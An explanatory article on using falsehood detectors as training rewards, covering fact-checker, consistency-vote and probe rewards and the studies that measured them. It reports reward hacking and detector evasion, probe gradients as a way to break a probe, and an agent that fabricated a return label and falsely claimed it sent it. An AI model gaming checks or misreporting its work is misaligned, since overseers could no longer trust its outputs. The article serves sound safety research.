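# Using a falsehood detector as a training reward: when models become more accurate and when they learn to pass the detector

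## How a falsehood detector becomes a reward

A falsehood detector is any procedure that scores a language model's output for untruth. Some detectors check claims against documents, some compare several of the model's answers to the same question, and some run a program that tests the output against a formal rule. Others use a second language model as a judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes while producing its output). Developers use detectors to monitor deployed models. They can also use detectors in training, by scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model until its answers score better.

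*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes many false statements to training and evaluation methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A reward that penalizes falsehoods would weaken the incentive to guess. Probes on the model's activations might do more, because dishonesty can be hard to detect from text alone. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) argues that training on activation scores could correct faults that no reader of the output would notice.

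The difficulty is that a model can raise its score either by stating fewer falsehoods or by switching to falsehoods that the detector does not flag.

### Falsehoods, lies and hallucinations

A falsehood is an untrue statement, regardless of what the model represents as true. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model represents as true or what its context plainly says. A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim stated as fact, and the term doesn't imply intent.

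*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being wrong. Its baseline is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. The model is inaccurate if that answer differs from the facts. It lies if, under pressure, it makes a statement that differs from that answer and is meant to convince someone. Either can happen without the other. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty measure accuracy instead.

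Establishing what a model "believes" is harder than this notation suggests. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) drop the condition about intent but keep the one about belief. Under their definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It might instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the contrary belief. Lies against context avoid this problem. If a model's instructions state that a cake contains nuts and the model tells a customer that the cake has none, the instructions are enough to show that the statement is a lie.

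The term "hallucination" doesn't specify what a claim is supposed to agree with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions would not, because it is true. Every detector has some such standard of truth built in, which determines what it can flag.

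| Detector | What it compares the output with | What it can flag | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Documents or a reference answer | Falsehoods that the evidence contradicts, including hallucinations | Claims on which the evidence is silent; whether a falsehood was a lie |
| Consistency test | The model's other answers to the same question | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | An error that the model repeats every time |
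| Program | A formal rule, a calculation or a software test | Any breach of the rule, whatever its cause | Everything outside the rule |
| Judge model | The judge's own knowledge and whatever records it receives | Falsehoods the judge recognises; lies that the records expose | Errors that the judge shares |
| Probe | The model's activations | Lies, where the activations carry a trace of them | Honest mistakes |

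Fact-checkers and programs are verifiers, which are detectors that check an output against evidence, a reference answer or a formal rule. A judge model becomes a verifier when it receives evidence to check against, and the evidence can matter more than the judge. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office and shopping tasks in simulated applications. One task was to forward a return-label email whose attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another created its own label file under the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. This second agent received the higher score for completing the task. Only the log of what the agent had seen and done showed that its report was false.

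### How good is a good detector?

Two rates describe a detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of falsehoods, or of lies, that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful outputs that it flags.

If 100 of 1,000 answers are false, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% catches 95 of the false answers, misses 5, and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 true ones. This makes it a good monitor, because more than nine in ten of its flags are right and the share of falsehoods drops from 10% to about 0.6% among the 896 answers that pass.

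Most detectors produce a graded score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold catches more falsehoods but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

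A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly, because AUROC summarises all thresholds and the detector uses only one at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise false claims in agents' reports and measured an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the transcripts that contained such claims. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%, though there were only 37 such transcripts. It is also easy to set the threshold incorrectly. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at an FPR of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for single words and word fragments, instead of averages over whole answers as the method was described. Correcting this lowered the detection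 rate on one test set to 73.2%. At that rate, a probe would miss 27 falsehoods in the batch of 1,000 answers instead of 5.

### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule for producing outputs, and the reward is a score for how good an output was. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The reward can come directly from a program or from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one a labeller would prefer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the methods in common use, and two of them recur in work on falsehood detectors.

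GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer's advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if the policy writes four answers, the detector might pass three, which each get a reward of 1, and flag one, which gets 0. Then μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and the flagged one has an advantage of about −1.73. If one of the three passing answers is a falsehood that the detector missed, training reinforces it as much as the two true ones. If all four answers pass, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal.

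DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without sampling new answers or using a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that this makes DPO sensitive to wrong labels, since nothing limits how far training can push the model toward the worse answer in a mislabelled pair.

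Training usually also includes a KL penalty for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, most often the model before reinforcement learning. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward. With β at 0.5, the probability of an answer that passes the detector rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative to one that is flagged. This factor is the same for truths and missed falsehoods, so their relative proportions don't change, and a kind of missed falsehood that was rare relative to the true answers to a prompt stays rare relative to them.

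### Where the detector enters

A detector can influence the labels on training data, supply the reward score, or add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

When the detector is used to help label training data, the policy is never rewarded directly on the detector's score. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) use a lie detector to choose which answers go to an expensive reviewer, then train the policy on the resulting preferences. The detector's mistakes still affect the policy, but only through the preference labels.

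When a detector supplies the reward, it scores every answer the policy tries, and a long training run includes a great many. The detector can be a fact-checker, a program, a judge or a probe. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probe scores to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own hallucinated claims, and reports 58% fewer hallucinations. Part of that reduction came from sampling 32 candidates at a time and keeping the best, rather than from training.

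Adding a detector's score to the loss reveals the most about how to pass the detector. A probe is a mathematical function of the activations, so training can calculate how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the probe's score, and then make the changes that lower it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes this from putting the probe's score in the reward, where no gradients pass through the probe, and describes the gradients as strong hints on how to break it. A fact-checker that searches the web provides no such gradients, so it cannot be used in the loss. Developers can leave the probe unchanged throughout training (a frozen probe) or fit it again on the changed model (a refitted probe).

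### Goodhart's law and the two outcomes

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The corresponding failure in machine learning is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Srivastava and Aggarwal cite experiments in which the score from a reward model kept rising after the quality it stood for had levelled off or begun to fall.

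Detector evasion is the form of reward hacking in which a model keeps producing falsehoods but the detector stops flagging them. Goodhart's law does not predict how much of it will occur. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. Experiments have found both effects. Goodfire's model hallucinated less, but Hollinsworth and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, note that models trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to conceal what it looked for. They also note that a strong enough KL penalty can prevent this when the monitor is a deception probe.

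Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave an early and precise account of why training might go the wrong way. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the security camera will show if the system takes a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine after the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers for cases simple enough for them to be confident.

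Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. Their answers agree on the simple cases, so training on those cases does not favor either one. They differ only when the tampering would fool a person. If the people who label the cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues worry that they have no argument ruling out the human simulator, though they do not claim that training would produce it.

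When a detector replaces the human labeller, the model has an incentive to predict the detector's verdicts rather than track the truth, and the batch of 1,000 answers shows how large that incentive is. The detector is wrong on 14 answers, because it missed 5 falsehoods and wrongly flagged 9 true answers. A model that tracks the truth would therefore match the detector's verdicts on 986 answers, 14 fewer than a model that predicts the detector.

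Whether a policy can exploit those 14 answers depends on what they have in common. Srivastava and Aggarwal distinguish random errors, which cancel out as data accumulate, from a consistent bias, which does not cancel out and which a policy learns as readily as the real signal. If the 5 missed falsehoods were random errors, the policy can learn nothing from them. If they share a feature, such as a subject on which the detector has little evidence, then using the detector as a reward reinforces that feature. The incentive to exploit it is small on questions the model can answer, since true answers already pass 99% of the time. It is much greater on questions the model cannot answer, because a falsehood the detector misses may be the only output that gets any reward, unless the model is also rewarded for admitting ignorance.

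You can't tell from the detector's flags alone whether training made the model more accurate or taught it to pass the detector. Suppose that after training the detector flags 20 answers in a new batch of 1,000, down from 104. The model may now state only 10 falsehoods, with the detector catching nearly all of them and raising about 10 false alarms. But the number of flags would be the same if the model stated 60 falsehoods and the detector caught 10, again with about 10 false alarms. In that case, the TPR would have fallen from 95% to 17%. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of truthfulness that was not used in training.

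## Rewarding long answers with an automatic fact-checker

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. A biography of a few hundred words can contain 40 separate claims, some right and some wrong. The reward has to be a single number, so the usual method is to check each claim separately and score the answer by the share found to be true. Training on that share can reduce falsehoods, but it can also change how much a model says and whether it answers the question.

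### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) developed the method on biographies, checking them against Wikipedia. A language model splits each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. For each atomic fact, a retrieval system fetches passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model uses them to judge whether the fact is true. The score is precision, F/T, where T is the number of atomic facts and F is the number that the evidence supports. Human annotators gave the early-2023 version of ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

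Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects in 2024 with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims that seem irrelevant, and looks for evidence with Google Search. In *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer found that SAFE still extracted unverifiable opinions and personal anecdotes, while its relevance step discarded some claims that were worth checking. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about events or states. It uses each claim as a search query and passes up to ten results to a model for a verdict. Annotators who compared the two tools' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

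VeriScore treats a claim as unsupported unless the search results support every part of it, so "unsupported" covers much more than false claims. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims against their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for about 42%. A detector that rejects every unsupported claim will therefore penalize some true ones, while one that rejects only contradicted claims will pass any falsehood for which the evidence is inconclusive.

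### Why precision pays for saying less

Suppose an answer has T claims, of which F are supported, and the model adds one more claim that has probability p of being right. The expected precision rises only if p is greater than F/T, the current precision. If every claim so far is supported, F/T is 1, and adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the expected precision. The answer with the highest expected precision is therefore the single claim most likely to be right.

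Min and colleagues found that, in all three systems they studied, facts late in a biography were less accurate than facts near the start. This strengthens the incentive to write less, since a model could raise its precision by stopping early. FActScore also leaves out prompts that a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues warn that a model can score higher by abstaining or writing less, and they recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

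A model can also keep its answers long by filling them with safe material. *Core* (2024) points out that vague or trivially true claims raise precision, as does repeating a safe claim in different words. It addresses this by counting only the informative claims.

SAFE and VeriScore discourage short answers by adding a measure of recall. They choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 20, an answer with a single, correct claim has perfect precision but an F1@K of only 10%, while an answer with 40 correct claims out of 50 gets 89%. Precision and F1@K can rank models differently. *HalluLens* (2025) summarizes SAFE results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5%, against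 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. However, this measure of recall counts every supported claim, even those irrelevant to the question.

### Meta's three-part reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta ran into both problems when they used VeriScore as a training reward. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had no specific details about his work, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

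They designed a reward with three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim add less than the one before. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. (Here μ is a weight, not the group average in the GRPO formula.) An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

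The table applies the formula, without the relevance term and with natural logarithms, to three answers.

| Correct claims | Precision F/T | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

With λ at 0, the answer with five correct claims scores highest. The extra 1 in the denominator penalizes the one-claim answer heavily, so this version of precision doesn't favor the shortest answer. With λ at 0.1, the long answer scores highest despite its ten false claims. It overtakes the five-claim answer when λ is about 0.026.

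Adding the relevance term with μ at 0.1 would not necessarily reverse this. If the judge preferred the five-claim answer to the original model's and rejected the long one, the long answer would still receive the higher reward, 1.16 compared with 1.11.

### What the training changed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They had a larger model write 7,000 factual questions, modelled on real users' prompts and on a factuality benchmark. For 3,000 of these, they sampled ten answers each and used supervised training to teach the model to imitate the most precise one. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO, with four answers per question. Their variant subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

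For comparison, they also trained a model with DPO on about 3,700 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair differed in precision by more than 0.1 but in length by no more than 10%, so that the model would not learn to prefer short answers.

The next table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

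| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supervised only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
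| GRPO, precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main result comes from the version that rewarded precision and relevance. The hallucination rate, which is 100% minus precision, fell by 23.1 percentage points. The number of supported claims per answer rose by 23% and the number of unsupported claims fell by about half, so the model didn't become more precise by saying less. The reward's detail term was switched off in this version, so it can't explain the added detail.

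Answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrate the change. The original model's answer included a made-up figure for annual visits to the emergency department. The trained model's answer added the hospital's street address and replaced the figure with a statement that the department was one of the busiest in the city. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing specific false claims with vaguer statements that were true.

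The precision-only reward did not shorten the answers either, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had warned that it would. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the answers became less relevant and the win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding a small reward for detail produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. The model hacked the reward without evading the detector, since the fact-checker correctly judged the statements true but the reward did not measure whether they answered the question.

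The last row of the table fits the worked example. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 left precision almost unchanged but increased unsupported claims from 12.8 to 17.0 per answer, and the win rate fell below 50% again. Precision alone is not enough to compare the models, because DPO nearly matched the main model's precision but the judge rated its answers much lower.

### How independent was the evaluation?

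Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to score answers in training and evaluation. In training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and judged the claims, in a version of VeriScore that took less than 5 seconds per answer instead of about 2 minutes. For evaluation, they used the original VeriScore with its own fine-tuned models. They also changed the relevance judge from the original Llama-3.1-8B model to GPT-4o.

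A policy that had only learned the quirks of the 70B checker would probably have lost much of its gain under the other checker. However, both versions of VeriScore define a claim the same way and search Google for evidence, so both are likely to pass a falsehood that the search results seem to support. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call the change of checker "partial evidence" against overfitting. They did not have people check the answers, citing a cost of $4 per answer.

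### One mark for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by a different team (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), replaces the graded score with an all-or-nothing one called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). A model checks the whole answer against documents from the web. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

Under this rule, the answers with one correct claim out of one and five out of five both get 1. The answer with 40 out of 50 gets 0 if the documents contradict any of its ten false claims. "I don't know" gets 1, and so does a falsehood that the documents don't address. Binary RAR therefore rewards a model for avoiding contradiction, which it can do by being right, declining to answer, or making claims that the documents can't confirm or refute.

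The incentive to be brief is strong. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and an answer with 50 claims passes 36% of the time. The KL penalty is the main counter to this incentive. Among answers that pass, it favors those the original model was already likely to give, including detailed ones. In one test, a KL coefficient of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The right strength seems to depend on the model, since the main run on the larger of the two models used 0.001.

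Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO. The 8B model's average hallucination rate on two long-answer benchmarks fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the reduction was in unsupported claims. Meta's main model, by contrast, added supported claims.

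On short questions, the trained model gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but correct answers as a share of all questions fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that share fell from about 49% to 44%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, the original and trained models were about equally accurate on both sets. Training had taught the model to withhold many of its wrong guesses and some of its right ones, without teaching it new facts or making it forget old ones.

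These results have better independent support than Meta's. GPT-4.1 models checked the long answers, while Qwen3-32B had supplied the reward. The evaluation was also stricter, requiring evidence for each claim, whereas the reward only checked for contradictions. If the model had merely switched to falsehoods that the documents didn't address, it should have scored badly on this test. The short questions had reference answers, so scoring them didn't require a search for evidence.

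The evidence that Binary RAR preserves other abilities is weaker. The 8B model's average score on ten benchmarks of general ability rose from 61.6 before training to 62.2 after. But Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so their procedure ruled out the largest losses in advance.

They also report that Binary RAR did better than a VeriScore reward. The VeriScore reward cut the average long-answer hallucination rate to 40.6%, but it also lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7% to 42.2%. That reward appears to have measured only precision. Meta's own precision-only version also reduced helpfulness, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Binary RAR beats Meta's full reward.

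Making the reward yes-or-no is not enough. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still fell. Rewarding the percentage of claims that the documents did not contradict made answers less relevant, and rewarding a factuality rating from 0 to 10 encouraged whatever style the checker rated highly. Only the version that judged the whole answer, with no partial credit, avoided these problems.

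### A test of both rewards

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with each reward as baselines for a method that teaches a model to mark how reliable its own reasoning steps are. The paper included Meta's detail and relevance terms and measured the results with a version of VeriScore that used GPT-5.

Gains in precision were much smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B, precision was 62.9% before training, 63.0% with the Meta-style reward, and 62.6% with Binary RAR. Across all five models and both rewards, the change ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.4. The clearest improvement was in recall, which rose by 10 to 13 points for the two Llama models. Average F1 scores for the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other on every model.

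Several differences could explain the gap. Luo and colleagues were testing a rival method and may have put less effort into tuning the baselines. They also gave the Llama models some initial training in reasoning. If the starting scores were measured after that training, they already include part of what Meta counted as a gain. Supervised training alone accounted for 10.9 of Meta's 23.1 points, so this would still leave about 12 points unexplained.

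The checker may matter as much as the training. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions, Meta measured Llama-3.1-8B's precision at 22.2% before training and 54.8% afterwards. Luo and colleagues measured 58.9% before training and 50.1% after training with the Meta-style reward. The gap between the two starting scores is larger than the whole improvement Meta reported, and precision rose in one evaluation but fell in the other. Initial training in reasoning is unlikely to explain all of these differences, because Meta's supervised stage raised the score only to 26.6%. Until someone scores both sets of answers with the same checker and has people verify a sample, the 23-point reduction is best read as specific to one training setup and one way of measuring.

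### When the checker is wrong

A checker can give accurate averages and still be a poor reward. Min and colleagues report that their best automatic estimates came within 2 points of the human scores, but those estimates are averages over many biographies, so wrongly passed claims can cancel wrongly failed ones. In training, each answer gets its own reward, and the policy can learn to make more of the claims that are wrongly passed and fewer of those that are wrongly failed. One of their checkers, which used ChatGPT, was better at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were passing unsupported ones. It estimated InstructGPT's precision at 47.6%, compared with 42.5% from human scoring.

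*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that when a lenient checker passes falsehoods, training reinforces them, so the average reward can rise while performance on the real task falls. A checker that wrongly rejects good answers also does harm, but it doesn't reinforce falsehoods in this way.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect by training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately lenient checkers, while an exact program scored every answer without influencing the training. Training on one of the lenient checkers produced a lower true reward than training on the exact score in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient checker with a different design led to even more reward hacking. No such exact program exists for fact-checking long answers, so a developer has to compare the training checker with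 a stronger but still imperfect one.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the scores used as a training reward with reference scores from a panel of stronger models, on answers to medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a model that checked each answer against a list of criteria, much as a fact-checker goes through a list of claims. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together throughout training. Even so, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the stronger checker newly credited in medicine, and 19–28% in science.

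## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

For many questions, a developer has no documents, answer key or formal rule to check answers against, and people can't label enough answers to make up for this. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as reasoning gets longer, and that experts may need a model's help to find errors on the hardest tasks.

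A consistency test avoids these drawbacks. The developer samples several answers to the same question and rewards the ones that match the most common answer. The idea comes from self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning from a model, without training it, and returns the answer they reach most often. Because the samples all come from one model, their agreement provides no independent evidence. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on such evidence.

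### When agreement tracks truth

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of samples. Whether its most common answer is correct depends on how the other 60% are divided among wrong answers. The table compares two possibilities, using ten samples and the GRPO formula for the advantage.

| | Shared error | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers | 60% on one answer | 20% on each of three answers |
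| Most common answer | Wrong | Right |
| Advantage of a right answer | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | +0.82 | −0.82 |

The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the same reward trains it in opposite directions. Errors in a long calculation tend to scatter because mistakes at different steps give different results, while all correct methods give the same answer. A common misconception or a misleading question, however, tends to produce the same wrong answer every time.

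Shared errors are common on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, 64 times. Taking the majority answer instead of a single sample lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Many of these drops were small. If a model answers a question correctly in 5% of samples, voting lowers its accuracy on that question to almost zero, and this counts the same as a 40-point drop. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

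Using the vote only where agreement is strong may not make it reliable. In Bahuguna's highest-agreement group, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did worse there than in its low-agreement group, and Bahuguna leaves the reason as an open problem. Neither model had special training in reasoning, so these figures may not hold for stronger models.

### Where the majority-vote reward leads

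The majority-vote reward for an answer y is

r(y) = 1 if y is the most common answer among the n samples, and 0 otherwise.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer, y\*, to 1, whether or not y\* is correct. Only samples that give y\* earn a reward, so each update raises the log-probability of y\* by an amount proportional to the current probability of y\* and to the squared size of the log-probability's gradient. This amount is never negative, so the log-probability rises towards 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1. The proof does not rule out that the log-probability levels off below 0. But the conclusion holds in the paper's simplified setting, where each possible answer has its own adjustable score, because there the gradient disappears only when the probability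 of y\* reaches 1.

The proof assumes that the vote always picks the most likely answer, which a finite sample doesn't guarantee. In the shared-error case with 16 samples per vote, the wrong answer wins about 72% of votes, the right answer wins about 14%, and the rest are ties. Training therefore moves unevenly, but on average still towards the wrong answer.

The other assumption is that the KL penalty is negligible. If the penalty's coefficient β were 0.5, the ideal solution in the shared-error case would raise the wrong answer's probability from 60% to about 92% and leave the right answer at 8%, which is bad but not a complete collapse. Zhang, Yao and colleagues set β to 0.0001, which is far too small to prevent one.

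If training made the model settle on the answer that was originally most likely for each question, its accuracy on the training questions would end up near that of the original model's majority vote. For Bahuguna's Qwen model, the gain on GPQA Diamond would be less than three percentage points, even though training would have made the model certain of nearly every answer.

### Early gains, then collapse

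Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which applies the majority-vote reward to a test's questions without using its answers. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared TTRL with training on the true answers to the same questions. The scores they reported for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems are below.

| Test | Before training | TTRL | Trained on true answers |
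|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column is an upper bound, since that model trained on the correct answers to the test questions. The TTRL gains are still large, and Zuo and colleagues reported that trained models could exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy. The proof by Zhang, Yao and colleagues can't explain this because it treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on questions where the vote is right can also improve its answers to questions where the vote was wrong.

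Zuo and colleagues also argued that a wrong vote can still provide a useful training signal, because it correctly gives 0 to every other wrong answer. This helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, but when they are all the same, only right answers get 0. Yang, Xia and colleagues consider the pull towards agreement a major limit on the method. When they trained on AIME 2024, agreement among the samples rose much faster than it did in training on true answers. Once agreement reached its ceiling, accuracy levelled off too, at around step 125.

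Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers at first improved about as much as one rewarded for matching the correct answers. With further training, it learned to give consistent wrong answers, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward stayed high.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested how widely this happens. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions in mathematics or science, labelling each question by a vote among 16 of the model's own answers. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

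Rahman and colleagues report that the collapsed science model gave 0 as its final answer whatever the problem was. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Since all the samples agreed, each one earned the full reward.

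This is an extreme form of detector evasion, because every answer became false and still passed the consistency test. The working also shows that the model could still solve these two problems. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a mathematics model trained by majority vote. It calculated and wrote down a sum of 142, then concluded that the sum was 0.

According to the proof, the model should settle on whichever answer to each question was most likely at the start. That doesn't explain a single answer to every question, since 0 was probably not the most likely answer for an amount of sucrose. A more plausible explanation is that giving one fixed answer produces perfect agreement even on questions where honest attempts would differ. This habit can spread between questions through the same shared weights that let useful skills spread.

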